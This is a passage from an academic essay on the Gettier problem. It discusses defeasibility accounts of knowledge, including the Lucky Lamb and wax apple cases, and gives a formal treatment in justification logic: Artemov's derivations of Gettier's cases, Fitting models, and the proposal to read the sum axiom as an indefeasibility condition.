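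The Lucky Lamb case, where Linus has inherited the car without knowing it, is harder for de Almeida and Fett's definition. Dr. Lamb correctly believes that Linus owns the car. The truth that he was lying to her suggests the falsehood that he does not own it, so the defeat looks misleading. The truth that he inherited the car implies the negation of this falsehood, as their definition requires of a restorer. They insist that it only creates a new justification, and Fett's extra test supports them, because the inheritance alone would justify the belief.

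But other truths pass both tests, such as the fact that every car in Linus's garage belongs to him. This alone doesn't imply that he owns a Lamborghini, but it does when combined with Dr. Lamb's evidence that he keeps one there. If this truth counts as a restorer, she knows after all.

Linus's lie shows that his behaviour was a poor sign that he owned the car, since he would have behaved the same way if his cousin had left it to someone else. This truth is enough to defeat Dr. Lamb's justification without the help of a falsehood. No similar truth applies to the professor, because seeing Tom close up in good light was an excellent sign that it was Tom. So de Almeida and Fett's reply succeeds against Turri's original example, but their definition of a restorer does not settle the Lucky Lamb case. We should look for a restorer only after checking that the defeat depends on a falsehood.

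### The wax apple

Valcarenghi argues that Klein's and Swain's conditions are both too weak. In the counterexample, a shopper stands in front of a display of a hundred real apples and one wax apple, which he could not tell from a real one. He happens to look at a real apple and believes that it is an apple. Valcarenghi thinks the shopper is right only by coincidence and does not know that it is an apple.

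A truth that genuinely defeats the shopper's justification is hard to find. If we add to his evidence that exactly one of the 101 items is wax, the probability that he is looking at an apple drops by less than one percentage point, so Valcarenghi concludes that he would still be justified. If we add only that at least one item is wax, he might lose his justification, but only by greatly overestimating how many are wax. On Klein's account this defeat is misleading, and on Swain's account the full truth about the display restores the justification. Both accounts therefore imply that the shopper knows.

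Valcarenghi gives a similar example in which an evil spirit tries to deceive people's senses, but a good spirit nearly always stops it. Someone sees a real horse in a field and correctly believes it is there. Valcarenghi concludes that no theory of this kind can succeed. If every defeater counts, the professor does not know who took the book, and if only ultimately undefeated ones count, the shopper knows he is looking at an apple.

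The argument assumes that the shopper does not know, which is doubtful. Most participants in the 2024 replication granted knowledge in the similar case of Darrel and his squirrel. But even if we accept Valcarenghi's verdict, the theory may explain it. If a probability of 100 in 101 is not enough for knowledge, the truth about the wax apple brings the shopper's support below the required level without suggesting anything false, so it is a genuine defeater. If the probability is enough, someone who has heard about the wax apple can still know that he is looking at a real one, and it would be strange if the shopper knew less just because he had not heard about it. Either way, the example does not refute the theory, though we cannot say whether the shopper knows until we decide how much support knowledge requires.

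### Knowing that one knows

Another objection, which Williams first made in 2015, is that although the theory allows ordinary knowledge, it does not allow us to know that we have it. He starts from the principle that if a concept consists partly in meeting a condition, we can know that the concept applies only if we know that the condition is met. For example, nobody can know that a figure is a triangle without knowing that it has three sides.

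Suppose you know that there is a computer screen in front of you. By Williams's principle, to know that you know this, you must know that no truth defeats your justification. He sees only two ways to find this out:

- By reflection alone. But reflection cannot rule out that a trick of the light is making a printer look like a screen.
- By checking every truth. But nobody can do this.

The theory therefore implies that you can never know that you have knowledge from experience, although surely you sometimes can. Williams thinks this objection also applies to Klein's later theory, which allows restorers.

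Borges (2016), in *A Failed Twist to an Old Problem*, defends Klein by arguing that you may know that your eyesight is good, that you have taken no drugs and that this is a normal case of seeing something, so you are in a position to know that there is no defeater. Borges also attacks a version of Williams's principle on which you must know by reflection alone that the condition is met. In the counterexample, Timmy, a first-year student, can know that his calculus professor is a mathematician even though he knows only from her word that she can prove theorems.

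Williams answers that he never required knowledge by reflection alone, so Timmy is no counterexample. This seems right. He also says that Borges begs the question, because knowing that this is a normal case of seeing a screen already includes knowing that a screen is there. A truth can also leave you justified in a belief while removing your justification for thinking that you *know* it. Suppose someone who looks like your biology teacher identifies a spider for you, but she is the teacher's twin, who is no expert but can classify spiders fairly accurately. If you learned this, you could still be justified in believing her, but not in thinking that you knew what the spider was.

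The weak step in Williams's argument is the claim that there are only two ways to know that nothing defeats a justification. We know many general truths, such as that no sparrow weighs a ton, without checking every instance. If what you see at close range in good light almost always turns out to be there, you have some reason to think that no truth defeats your justification this time. Williams allows that past experience can support the belief that your present experience is accurate.

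This answer works better for Klein's later theory than for his 1971 definition. People say so many false things that there may well be a misleading truth against almost any belief, so experience gives us little reason to think a given belief has none. Experience gives us much better reason to think that, when we see something clearly, any defeaters are misleading.

### Testing a proposed defeater

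To test a proposed defeater, start with the belief and the person's actual reasons for it.

1. Check that the proposed defeater is true and that the person does not already believe it.
2. Add it to her reasons and change nothing else. In particular, do not imagine how she would have found it out. If her reasons are still good enough for knowledge, it is not a defeater.
3. If they are not, work out what does the damage. It may be that something her reasons depend on is false, or that her reasons are a poor sign of what she concludes from them. If a claim of this kind is true and is enough to take away her justification, the defeater is genuine, and she does not know.
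4. If the damage depends on a false claim, look for a truth that rules out this claim and lets her original reasons support her belief again. If there is one, the defeater is misleading.

Finding one misleading defeater does not show that the person knows, because another truth may be a genuine defeater.

For example, Ana believes that there is a parcel for her at the front desk, but a driver has taken the box. If we add this truth to her reasons, they no longer support her belief. The defeater is genuine because the box's actual absence undermines her reasons. Learning about her brother's present would only give her a new reason for the belief.

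Now suppose that the box is still at the desk, but a colleague has been telling people that the desk closed last week. His remark falsely suggests that Ana's box cannot be there. The restorer is the fact that he was thinking of another building. His remark is therefore a misleading defeater, and Ana can still know that her box is at the desk.

We can't use the procedure to decide the shopper's case unless we know how much support is good enough at step 2. Step 3 can also be unclear. In the version of Ana's story where the driver puts the box back, the fact that he took it falsely suggests that the box is gone. But it also suggests that the courier's earlier photograph is a poor sign of where the box is now, and people may reasonably disagree about whether that is true.

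Fett discusses a similar case, in which someone in a bar believes that his glass contains pure water. He is right, but only because a man who would have poisoned it has just won the lottery and left the glass alone. One could say that the would-be poisoner matters only if his presence suggests the falsehood that the water is dangerous, or that his presence is enough to make the water's look and taste a poor sign that it is pure. Fett describes a defeating chain for each view, but the theory does not determine which to use.

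## Justification logic: terms, axioms and models

Testing a proposed defeater involves adding a truth to someone's reasons for a belief, so a formal version of the test needs symbols for reasons. Epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief that Georg Henrik von Wright and Jaakko Hintikka developed in the 1950s and 1960s, has no such symbols. Its formula □F means that F is true in every possible world (a complete way things might be) that the person cannot rule out. F may still be false when □ stands for belief, so logicians add the axiom □F→F ("if □F, then F") when it stands for knowledge. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justification Logic* (2011) points out, □ with this axiom covers the belief and truth conditions of the JTB definition but not the justification condition.

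With one operator for knowledge and another for justified belief, we could describe a Gettier case in three claims: B is true, the person justifiably believes B, and the person does not know B. Artemov (2017), in *Epistemic Modeling with Justifications*, accepts that such a language can handle Gettier's cases, which he considers relatively simple. But the same three claims describe Smith's coins, his belief about Barcelona and Ana's parcel, and they do not show what went wrong in any of them.

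Leaving the justification unspecified is a worse problem when there are two reasons for the same truth. Artemov's example is the equation 16/64 = 1/4. Dividing the numerator and denominator by 16 is a valid way to reach it. Crossing out the two sixes also gives the right answer, but only by coincidence. If we say only that a pupil has a justification for the equation, we have not said which method she used.

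Timothy Williamson has constructed Gettier cases within ordinary epistemic logic. *A note on Williamson's Gettier cases in epistemic logic* (2024) argues that these cases depend on a choice of accessible worlds that a defender of the JTB definition can reject. Even if Williamson is right, his framework has no symbol for the reason behind a belief.

Ordinary epistemic logic also includes the axiom □(F→G)→(□F→□G), so anyone who knows F and knows that F implies G automatically knows G. Artemov noted in *The Logic of Justification* (2008) that, by this standard, everyone who knows the rules of chess should know whether White has a winning strategy.

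### From proofs to reasons

Justification logic began in the study of mathematical proof. In 1933 Kurt Gödel read □F as "F is provable" and gave it the axioms of a system called S4. He wanted to explain intuitionistic logic, in which a statement counts as true only if it has a proof. One of his axioms was □F→F, since whatever is provable should be true. Fitting (2018), in *What Are Justification Logics?*, explains the problem with this axiom if "provable" means provable in standard arithmetic. When F is a contradiction, the axiom amounts to the claim that arithmetic is consistent, which arithmetic cannot prove, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

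In a lecture in Vienna in 1938, Gödel suggested using "t is a proof of F" instead, where t names a particular proof. This avoids the trouble because we can check line by line whether t proves F. If it does, arithmetic proves F, and if it does not, arithmetic proves that it does not. Either way, arithmetic proves "if t is a proof of F, then F". According to *On Two Models of Provability* (2012), Gödel did not give a complete set of principles for this notation, and the lecture was not published until 1995. By then Artemov had independently had the same idea and developed it into the Logic of Proofs, or LP, in which t:F means that t is a proof of F. In justification logic, t can be any kind of reason, including a fallible one.

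### The language and its axioms

The language has terms, which name reasons, and formulas, which express claims. The simplest terms are variables x, y, z, for unspecified reasons, and constants a, b, c, for reasons to accept basic logical principles. If s and t are terms, so are s·t (application) and s+t (sum). Formulas are built from sentence letters using ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and"), ∨ ("or") and → ("if … then"). If t is a term and F is a formula, t:F is a formula, read as "t is a justification for F". The formula t:F can itself have a justification, so y:(x:F) means that y justifies the claim that x justifies F.

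The application axiom is:

> s:(F→G) → (t:F → (s·t):G)

If s is a reason for "if F, then G" and t is a reason for F, then s·t is a reason for G. This is the formal counterpart of Gettier's assumption that deduction preserves justification. Unlike his version, the axiom does not require anyone to have made the deduction, so it is still an idealisation. But the term records which reasons the conclusion needs, and longer arguments produce longer terms.

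Naming the reasons also helps with a puzzle about Goldman's barn. Suppose none of the fake barns is red, and the driver sees a real red barn. She seems to know that it is a red barn but not that it is a barn, although the first claim entails the second. Let u be her reason for believing it is a barn, and v her reason for believing it is a red barn. In ordinary epistemic logic, □(red barn) implies □(barn), so she knows that it is a barn, although she was supposed only to believe it. In justification logic, application gives (a·v):(barn), where a justifies the step from "red barn" to "barn". So the driver can know that it is a barn for reason a·v, even though reason u is not good enough. The judgment that v gives knowledge and u does not comes from the story, not from the logic.

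There are two sum axioms:

> s:F → (s+t):F  
> t:F → (s+t):F

A sum s + t is a reason for everything that either s or t is a reason for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares s and t to two volumes of an encyclopedia. If one volume contains enough evidence for F, so does the set. The principle suits proofs better than fallible evidence, since the second volume might contain a correction to the first.

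Pooling reasons is different from drawing a conclusion from them. If x is a reason for A and y is a reason for B, then x+y is a reason for A and also a reason for B, but the axioms do not make it a reason for A∧B. To get a reason for A∧B, we apply a constant c, which justifies A→(B→(A∧B)), to x and then apply the result to y, which gives the term (c·x)·y.

### The systems J, JT and LP

These axioms, together with ordinary propositional logic, make up the system J₀. Its only rule is modus ponens, which derives G from F and F→G. J₀ proves no formula of the form t:F, only conditional claims about what would be justified if something else were. It suits a sceptic who does not accept even logical axioms as justified.

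To model a less sceptical agent, we add a constant specification, which lists axioms and the constants that justify them. If A is an axiom, the list may include a:A, then b:(a:A), and so on. The list can be empty, as in J₀, or finite. It is "axiomatically appropriate" if every axiom, including each one that the list adds, has a constant that justifies it, and "total" if every constant justifies every axiom. The system J uses the total list, which gives the rule that all logical axioms have justifications.

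Other systems add further axioms to J:

| System | Added axioms | Kind of reason it describes |
|---|---|---|
| J | None | Reasons that may support falsehoods |
| JT | t:F → F (factivity) | Reasons that support only truths |
| LP | Factivity, and t:F → !t:(t:F) | Proofs that someone can check |

The term !t in LP stands for a check of t, such as a referee's report confirming that a proof is correct.

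Gettier's cases must be formalized in J rather than JT, because in JT Smith could have no justification for the false claim that Jones owns a Ford. Adopting factivity for all reasons formalizes the infallibilist reply to Gettier.

### A short derivation

In Gettier's second case, let A be "Jones owns a Ford", B "Brown is in Barcelona", and x Smith's evidence for A. J has a four-line proof that x leads to a justification for A∨B:

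1. A→(A∨B). This is a logical axiom.
2. a:(A→(A∨B)). The constant a justifies line 1.
3. a:(A→(A∨B)) → (x:A → (a·x):(A∨B)). This is an instance of application.
4. x:A → (a·x):(A∨B). This follows from lines 2 and 3 by modus ponens.

The term a·x combines a logical principle with Smith's evidence about Jones's car, and it includes no evidence about Brown.

### Internalization

J can also justify its own theorems. If J proves F, then there is a term p such that J proves p:F. Logicians call this property internalization, and they prove it by following the proof of F line by line:

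- If a line is an axiom or belongs to the constant specification, there is a constant that justifies it.
- If a line G comes from X→G and X by modus ponens, we already have terms s and t that justify those two earlier lines. By application, s·t justifies G.

For example, let b justify line 2 of the derivation above, and let c justify line 3. Line 4 follows from these by modus ponens, so c·b justifies it. The method works for any axiomatically appropriate constant specification, but not for J₀, which has no constants to start from. It also applies only to theorems, so the fact that Brown is in Barcelona does not by itself give anyone a reason to believe it.

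J and LP also correspond exactly to ordinary epistemic logics. If we replace every term and its colon in a theorem of J with □, we get a theorem of K, the simplest standard logic for □. Conversely, an algorithm can replace the boxes in any theorem of K with suitable terms to produce a theorem of J. LP and S4 correspond in the same way. We can therefore read □F as "there is a reason for F", without saying what the reason is.

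### Fitting models

The axioms tell us what follows from what. To show that something does not follow, we need models. In 2005 the logician Melvin Fitting combined the possible worlds of epistemic logic with an evidence function, which determines which terms count as evidence for which formulas at each world. In a Fitting model, t:F is true at a world exactly when:

1. F is true at every world accessible from it, and
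2. the evidence function admits t as evidence for F there.

The accessible worlds are those compatible with what the person believes, so the first condition is the usual one for belief. Fitting compares the second condition to a judge's decision to admit testimony that a jury must still assess, because the evidence is relevant to F but F may be false.

The evidence function must satisfy conditions that match the axioms. If it admits s as evidence for F→G and t as evidence for F at some world, it must admit s·t as evidence for G there. It must also admit s+t as evidence for every formula for which it admits s or t, and each constant as evidence for every formula the constant specification assigns to it. The theorems of J are exactly the formulas true at every world of every such model.

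Ana's parcel case has a simple model with two worlds. Let B mean that the courier's box is at the desk, and let P mean that her brother's present is there. We write "there is a parcel for Ana at the desk" as B∨P. World 1 is the actual world, where the box is gone but the present is there. World 2 is the situation as Ana believes it to be, with the box and no present. World 2 is the only world accessible from either world. Let x be the delivery notice with its photograph. The evidence function admits x for B at both worlds, and otherwise admits only what the rules require.

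| Formula | At world 1 | Why |
|---|---|---|
| B | False | A driver has taken the box |
| x:B | True | B is true at world 2, and x is evidence for B |
| B∨P | True | The present is at the desk |
| (a·x):(B∨P) | True | B∨P is true at world 2, and a·x is evidence for it |
| x:P | False | P is false at world 2, and x is not evidence for P |
| x:(B∨P) | False | B∨P is true at world 2, but x alone is not evidence for it |

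Ana has a justification for the false claim B and for the true claim B∨P. The last row shows that a reason for one formula need not be a reason for everything that follows from it, or even for a logically equivalent formula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Justification Logic* describes a model in which x justifies P but not P∧P. Justification logic allows this deliberately, because a proof that 0 = 0 is not a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, although both are true in every possible world.

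In models of JT, every world must be accessible from itself. Imposing this condition on Ana's model makes x:B false at world 1, because B is false there. But (a·x):(B∨P) remains true, since B∨P is true at both worlds and the evidence function still admits a·x. Factivity alone is therefore not enough for knowledge, since Ana now has a factive justification for her conclusion but no longer has one for its premise.

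We could avoid this result by having the evidence function admit a term for a formula only where the term actually justifies it. Then x would not count as evidence for B at world 1, and a·x would not have to count as evidence for B∨P. But then whether the delivery notice was even relevant evidence would depend on a driver Ana never saw.

### Models with one world

In 1997, before Fitting's work, Alexey Mkrtychev introduced simpler models with only one world. For factive systems such as JT and LP, t:F is true in such a model exactly when F is true and the evidence function admits t as evidence for F. In Fitting's terms, the one world is accessible from itself.

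In a model for J, the world does not have to be accessible from itself. If it isn't, there is no accessible world where F could be false, so Fitting's first condition is met automatically. Then t:F is true whenever the evidence function admits t for F, even if F is false. In Ana's case, we could make x:B true while B is false just by listing x as evidence for B.

For J, JT and LP, every formula that is not a theorem fails in some one-world model, so one-world models are enough to determine what the axioms imply. Mkrtychev used his one-world models to show that a mechanical procedure can decide whether a formula is a theorem of LP. Artemov recommends richer models because they represent evidence and belief more naturally. A second world lets us show how Ana thinks things are at the desk, as well as which formulas her evidence supports.

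### What makes something a good reason

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, justification logic "does not directly analyze" what it is for t to justify F. It only gives axioms for the relation, much as ordinary logic does for "or". We could let x be a horoscope instead of a delivery notice, and every theorem would still hold. An evidence function may even admit every term as evidence for every formula, so whoever builds the model has to decide which terms count as evidence for which formulas.

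This neutrality suits Gettier's argument, but J therefore cannot determine which kind of justification knowledge requires. *Knowledge, Justification, and Adequate Reasons* (2014) argues that Gettier cases challenge the JTB definition only on an internalist conception of justification, roughly one that depends on the believer's own perspective. J by itself uses the same colon for internalist and externalist justification.

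The axioms of J rule out some readings of t:F, such as "t makes F at least 95% likely". If x makes A 96% likely, y makes B 96% likely, and the two claims are independent, then A∧B is only about 92% likely. Yet application gives (c·x)·y as a justification for A∧B. Under application, justification is preserved however many uncertain premises we combine. Gettier's principle was weaker because it concerned deductions from a single proposition.

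## How to write Gettier's first case in justification logic

In Gettier's first case, Smith deduces his conclusion from a single proposition, so a formal version only has to apply one logical principle to his evidence. Artemov formalized the case in a 2007 technical report and published the result in 2008. He chooses a vocabulary, lists the assumptions, derives Smith's conclusion from them, and describes a model in which all the assumptions are true.

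### Vocabulary and assumptions

Artemov uses two predicates. J(x) means that x gets the job, and C(x) means that x has ten coins in his pocket. (J is also the name of the logic, but the predicate always has brackets after it.)

"The man who will get the job" is a definite description, which refers to the only person who fits it. Logicians write it as ιxJ(x), with the Greek letter iota, and read it as "the x such that J(x)". Smith's conclusion is then C(ιxJ(x)).

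In Gettier's wording, Smith's premise is that "Jones is the man who will get the job" and has ten coins in his pocket. Let u be Smith's evidence for this, namely the president's assurance and the coin count. We can then state the case in four assumptions:

1. u:[(Jones = ιxJ(x)) ∧ C(Jones)]. Smith's evidence justifies the premise.
2. ¬J(Jones). Jones does not get the job.
3. Smith = ιxJ(x). Smith is the man who gets it.
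4. C(Smith). Smith has ten coins in his pocket.

Only assumption 1 contains a justification term, because Smith has no evidence for the others. Assumption 2 follows from assumption 3, since Smith and Jones are different people, but listing it makes clear which of Smith's beliefs is false.

### The derivation

The derivation of Smith's conclusion uses only assumption 1:

1. (Jones = ιxJ(x)) → (C(Jones) → C(ιxJ(x))). If Jones is the man who will get the job, and Jones has ten coins, then that man has ten coins. This is an axiom about identity.
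2. [(Jones = ιxJ(x)) ∧ C(Jones)] → C(ιxJ(x)). This follows from line 1 by propositional logic.
3. s:{[(Jones = ιxJ(x)) ∧ C(Jones)] → C(ιxJ(x))}. Line 2 is a theorem, so internalization provides a term s that justifies it.
4. u:[(Jones = ιxJ(x)) ∧ C(Jones)] → (s·u):C(ιxJ(x)). This follows from line 3 by application.
5. (s·u):C(ιxJ(x)). This follows from line 4 and assumption 1 by modus ponens.

The term s·u contains no evidence about Smith's own pocket.

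Assumptions 3 and 4 imply that the conclusion is true. Smith is the man who will get the job, and he has ten coins, so C(ιxJ(x)). This argument shares no assumptions with the argument that Smith is justified. If Jones had got the job, the conclusion would have been true because of the facts that Smith had evidence for.

J has no symbol for knowledge, so the last step of Gettier's argument, that Smith does not know his conclusion, remains informal.

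### A model with two worlds

A Fitting model like the one for Ana's parcel shows that the four assumptions are consistent. Only world 2 is accessible from world 1.

| | World 1 (actual) | World 2 (believed) |
|---|---|---|
| J(Jones) | False | True |
| J(Smith) | True | False |
| C(Jones) | True | True |
| C(Smith) | True | False |
| ιxJ(x) refers to | Smith | Jones |

At both worlds, the evidence function admits u as evidence for Smith's premise and s as evidence for the theorem in line 2. Otherwise it admits only what the rules require.

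The premise is false at world 1 because Jones does not get the job, but u still justifies it there, because the premise is true at world 2 and u is evidence for it. The conclusion is true at world 1 because of Smith's coins and at world 2 because of Jones's. The evidence function must also admit s·u for the conclusion, so (s·u):C(ιxJ(x)) is true at world 1. No term justifies C(Smith) at world 1, because C(Smith) is false at world 2.

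The model differs slightly from Gettier's story. Since C(Smith) is false at the only accessible world, Smith is convinced in the model that he does not have ten coins, whereas in the story he has no idea how many he has. Artemov's 2006 lecture has the same feature. In Artemov's 2008 lecture, C(Smith) is true at the believed world, so Smith is convinced, without any evidence, that he does have ten.

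We can avoid both results by adding a third world that differs from world 2 only in that C(Smith) is true. If this world and world 2 are both accessible from world 1, Smith has no belief about his own coins. Everything else stays the same, because Jones gets the job and has ten coins at both accessible worlds.

### Replacing the description

Bertrand Russell proposed in 1905 that sentences containing "the" can be rewritten without it. On his account, "the man who will get the job has ten coins" means that exactly one man will get the job and that he has ten coins:

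> ∃x[J(x) ∧ ∀y(J(y) → y = x) ∧ C(x)]

The symbols ∃x and ∀y mean "there is an x such that" and "for every y". If Jones and Smith are the only candidates, the formula amounts to P ∨ Q, where

- P is J(Jones) ∧ ¬J(Smith) ∧ C(Jones), and
- Q is J(Smith) ∧ ¬J(Jones) ∧ C(Smith).

P stands for Smith's premise that Jones is the man who will get the job and has ten coins, and u is Smith's justification for it. Smith infers P ∨ Q from P. Since a constant a justifies the axiom P→(P∨Q), we get (a·u):(P∨Q). But P is false, so P ∨ Q is true only because of Q, which Smith has no justification for.

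Gettier's second case has the same form, with the conclusion (a·x):(A∨B). Its assumptions are x:A, ¬A and B, where A is "Jones owns a Ford" and B is "Brown is in Barcelona". In Artemov's model, A is true only at the believed world and B only at the actual one.

The cases still differ in whether Smith has reason to deny the proposition that makes his conclusion true. In the second case, that proposition is B, which is unrelated to A, and Smith has no reason to accept or reject it. In the first case, it is Q, which cannot be true if P is, so Smith's evidence for P also justifies him in believing that Q is false.

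### If both men could get the job

Gettier gives Smith two separate pieces of evidence, so it is natural to use two terms. Let v be the president's assurance and w the coin count, with v:J(Jones) and w:C(Jones). Artemov's 2008 lecture takes this approach and writes the conclusion without a description:

> [J(Jones)→C(Jones)] ∧ [J(Smith)→C(Smith)]

This means that if Jones gets the job he has ten coins, and if Smith gets it he has ten coins. The conclusion no longer follows from the assumptions, as this countermodel shows:

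| | World 1 (actual) | World 2 (believed) |
|---|---|---|
| J(Jones) | False | True |
| J(Smith) | True | True |
| C(Jones) | True | True |
| C(Smith) | True | False |

Again, only world 2 is accessible from world 1. This time the evidence function admits every term as evidence for every formula, so a justification can fail only if the formula is false at world 2. Both v:J(Jones) and w:C(Jones) are true at world 1, and so are the facts of Gettier's story. But at world 2 Smith gets the job without having ten coins, so the conclusion is false there and no term can justify it at world 1.

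Smith may expect the company to hire both applicants. In that case, the president's assurance about Jones and the count of Jones's coins give him no evidence about the coins of the other successful applicant.

What is missing is the assumption that only one man will get the job, or J(Jones)→¬J(Smith). It is not enough for this to be true. It is already true at world 1 of the countermodel, because J(Jones) is false there. Smith must be justified in believing it, so we need a further term z with z:[J(Jones)→¬J(Smith)]. Artemov then derives the conclusion as follows:

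1. (z·v):¬J(Smith). If Jones gets the job, Smith does not, and v is a reason to think Jones will get it.
2. p:{¬J(Smith)→[J(Smith)→C(Smith)]}. The formula after p is a logical truth, so internalization supplies p.
3. (p·(z·v)):[J(Smith)→C(Smith)]. This follows from lines 1 and 2 by application.
4. c:{C(Jones)→[J(Jones)→C(Jones)]}. The constant c justifies an axiom.
5. (c·w):[J(Jones)→C(Jones)]. This follows from line 4 and w:C(Jones) by application.
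6. ((d·(c·w))·(p·(z·v))):{[J(Jones)→C(Jones)] ∧ [J(Smith)→C(Smith)]}. The constant d justifies the axiom that lets us join two claims with "and".

In line 3, Smith is justified in believing that if he gets the job he has ten coins. His justification is his belief that he will not get the job, since in this logic "if F, then G" is true whenever F is false. In the long term in line 6, z·v marks where the false belief enters the argument. Artemov points out that the derivation never uses the sum operation.

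### The case without the coins

Artemov also argues that Gettier did not need the coins. In Artemov's shorter version, Smith is justified in believing that Jones will get the job, and infers that Jones or Smith will get it. In fact, Smith gets it. The assumptions are v:J(Jones), ¬J(Jones) and J(Smith), and the conclusion is (a·v):[J(Jones)∨J(Smith)].

This is Gettier's second case with different sentences. "Jones will get the job" replaces "Jones owns a Ford", and "Smith will get the job" replaces "Brown is in Barcelona". The shorter version doesn't need z, because "Jones or Smith will get the job" is still true if both get it.

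Without the coins, however, Smith may know that either he or Jones will get the job. If he knows that they are the only applicants and that the company must hire one of them, he has a sound reason to believe this conclusion. The reason does not depend on his mistake about Jones, so he knows the conclusion. To get a Gettier case, we must add a third applicant whom Smith has ruled out only because of what the president told him.

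The original story does not need a third applicant. Even if Smith knows that the job will go to him or Jones, he has no sound reason to think that the man who gets the job has ten coins, because he has not counted his own. The logical form does not require the coins, but they keep Smith from having another good reason for his conclusion.

### Choices that can go wrong

Formalizing a case involves several choices, and a poor choice usually produces a result that conflicts with the story.

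| Poor choice | Result |
|---|---|
| Treating C(Smith) as an axiom instead of a fact | Smith has a justification for believing that he has ten coins |
| Replacing ιxJ(x) with "Smith" inside a justified formula | The same |
| Leaving out z, or adding its formula without a justification | No term justifies Smith's conclusion |
| Writing the conclusion with "if" when the story says "the man" | The conclusion is true even if nobody gets the job |
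| Using a logic in which all justifications are factive | Smith's justification contradicts the facts |
| Using too few sentence letters | The formulas also describe ordinary knowledge |

Even though Smith is the man who will get the job, the replacement in the second row would turn (s·u):C(ιxJ(x)) into (s·u):C(Smith), so that counting Jones's coins would justify Smith in believing something about his own coins. Smith could make this replacement only if he had a reason to think that he would get the job. The identity axiom in the original derivation did not cause this problem because it applied to a formula without justification terms.

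Artemov's 2006 lecture includes a case that illustrates the last row. A visitor walks into a room, sees a life-size replica of Jones in Jones's chair, and concludes that Jones is in the room. She is right, because Jones is hiding under the desk. If R means "Jones is in the room" and x is what the visitor saw, Artemov assumes only x:R and R. But both would also be true if she had seen Jones himself. To represent her mistake, we can add a letter F for "the figure in the chair is Jones" and assume x:F and ¬F. Her belief in R then rests on a justified false belief, as in Gettier's own cases.

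The formulas for Gettier's second case have a similar gap. The assumptions x:A, ¬A and B would still be true if Smith had a letter from Brown with a Barcelona postmark, but then he would know the conclusion. Gettier excludes this by stipulating that Smith has no idea where Brown is. No single formula of J expresses that no term justifies B, so in practice we have to build the stipulation into the model.

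Egré, Marty and Renne (2014), in *Knowledge, Justification, and Reason-Based Belief*, use a language that can express it. They encode Gettier's second case as

> r:p ∧ Br ∧ ¬p ∧ q

where p is "Jones owns a Ford", q is "Brown is in Barcelona", and r is Smith's reason for believing p. Br means that Smith accepts this reason, that is, he believes it is adequate. They note that we must also assume that Smith accepts no reason for q. An extended version of their language can quantify over reasons, so we can write this as (∀s)(s:q→¬Bs), meaning that Smith does not accept any reason that supports q.

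Separating r:p from Br also allows for a person who has a reason but does not trust it. Artemov combines the two by reading t:F as "the agent accepts t as a justification for F".

The simpler system does not record Smith's inference. In it, a reason supports everything that follows logically from what it supports, so r itself is a reason for p∨q, and no new term like a·x appears. Egré and colleagues accept this limitation to keep the system simple. It hardly matters in Gettier's second case, where Smith takes only one step, but it matters more in the version of the first case with separate evidence, because the term in line 6 shows which reasons each half of the conclusion depends on.

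### Did Gettier hide any assumptions?

According to Artemov, formalizing the case serves to "reveal hidden assumptions and redundancies in Gettier's reasoning". The detail about the coins is redundant, and the hidden assumption is that Smith has a justified belief that he and Jones cannot both get the job.

Whether Gettier hid this assumption depends on which part of his text we formalize. His premise is that Jones is *the man* who will get the job, which on Russell's account already implies that nobody else will, so the derivation with u needed no further assumption. But the only evidence Gettier describes for this premise is that the president said Jones would be selected. This supports the premise only if Smith also has reason to think that there is one job for one person. Gettier doesn't say so, and most readers assume it without noticing.

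The gap is easier to miss when philosophers shorten the premise. Boongaling (2024), in *Gettier's Case I and the Inseparability Argument*, sets out Gettier's reasoning in twelve steps and shortens the premise to "Jones will get the job, and Jones has ten coins in his pocket". One of the steps is that this premise logically entails the conclusion. The entailment fails in world 2 of the countermodel, where both men get the job and only Jones has ten coins.

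Boongaling's own objection to Gettier relies on the same assumption. He argues that we should assess Smith's conclusion together with his evidence for it, and that this evidence must be consistent with the circumstances that make the conclusion true. Smith's evidence includes "Jones will get the job", while the conclusion is true because Smith will get it. Boongaling finds these inconsistent and concludes that Smith is not justified, but they are inconsistent only if there is just one job.

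Justification logic keeps a belief together with its evidence, as Boongaling demands, because the term s·u contains u. But Smith's conclusion is still justified in this logic. Boongaling gets a different result because he requires the evidence to fit the actual facts. His procedure also classifies every false belief as unjustified, so it rules out fallible justification.

The missing assumption does not weaken Gettier's counterexample. We can repair the story by having the president say that there is only one job, which is unlikely to change anyone's verdict about Smith. We could have found this gap in the story with ordinary epistemic logic, without justification terms, because every term in the countermodel is evidence for every formula, so t:F means only that F is true at every accessible world.

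In *Gettier Problems and Logical Properties of Justification*, Rajlich identifies an unstated assumption in Gettier's second case: if Smith is justified in believing that Jones owns a Ford, but not in believing that Brown is in Barcelona, then he is justified in believing that one or the other is true. Rajlich proves that any assumption about justification alone that yields Gettier's result implies this one. He concludes that we can keep the definition of knowledge as justified true belief by rejecting this assumption.

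The proof is sound, but Gettier did supply the assumption. His principle that deduction preserves justification implies it, given that Smith made the deduction.

In justification logic, the second case needs only the application axiom and one constant, which justifies A→(A∨B). In J₀, which has no constants, Smith's evidence for A does not yield a justification for A∨B. A defender of the definition who wants to block the inference must therefore reject the application axiom or deny that Smith is justified in accepting A→(A∨B), one of the simplest truths of logic.

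## Whether the sum axiom expresses the indefeasibility condition

Neither of Artemov's derivations of Smith's conclusion uses the sum operation, but elsewhere in the 2007 report he proposes one of the sum axioms, s:F → (s+t):F, as a formal version of Lehrer and Paxson's indefeasibility condition. The axiom implies that a reason for F is still a reason for F after we pool it with any other reason. If Artemov is right, justification logic already contains the fourth condition that Lehrer and Paxson wanted to add to truth, belief and justification.

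### Artemov's translation

Artemov starts from a one-sentence version of the condition: no further truth would have defeated the subject's justification had she known it. He turns this into a formula in four steps.

1. "Further truth" becomes "further evidence".
2. The language has no tenses, so "further evidence" becomes any justification t.
3. "There is no t that defeats the justification" becomes "every t fails to defeat it".
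4. "t does not defeat s:F" becomes s:F → (s+t):F.

He presents the first step as one reading among several. Others, such as treating the further truth as an update to what the subject knows, cannot be expressed in the language of his logic.

Artemov starts from a common summary of Lehrer and Paxson's view that is not one of their three definitions. They add a truth q to the evidence p and ask whether p and q together still completely justify h. They do not ask what would have happened if S had known q, the question that causes trouble in Feldman's radio case. In this respect, Artemov's formula is closer to their definition than his starting sentence is, because s+t adds evidence to s and changes nothing else.

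The other parts of their final definition fare worse:

| For q to defeat the justification that p gives S for h | In Artemov's formula |
|---|---|
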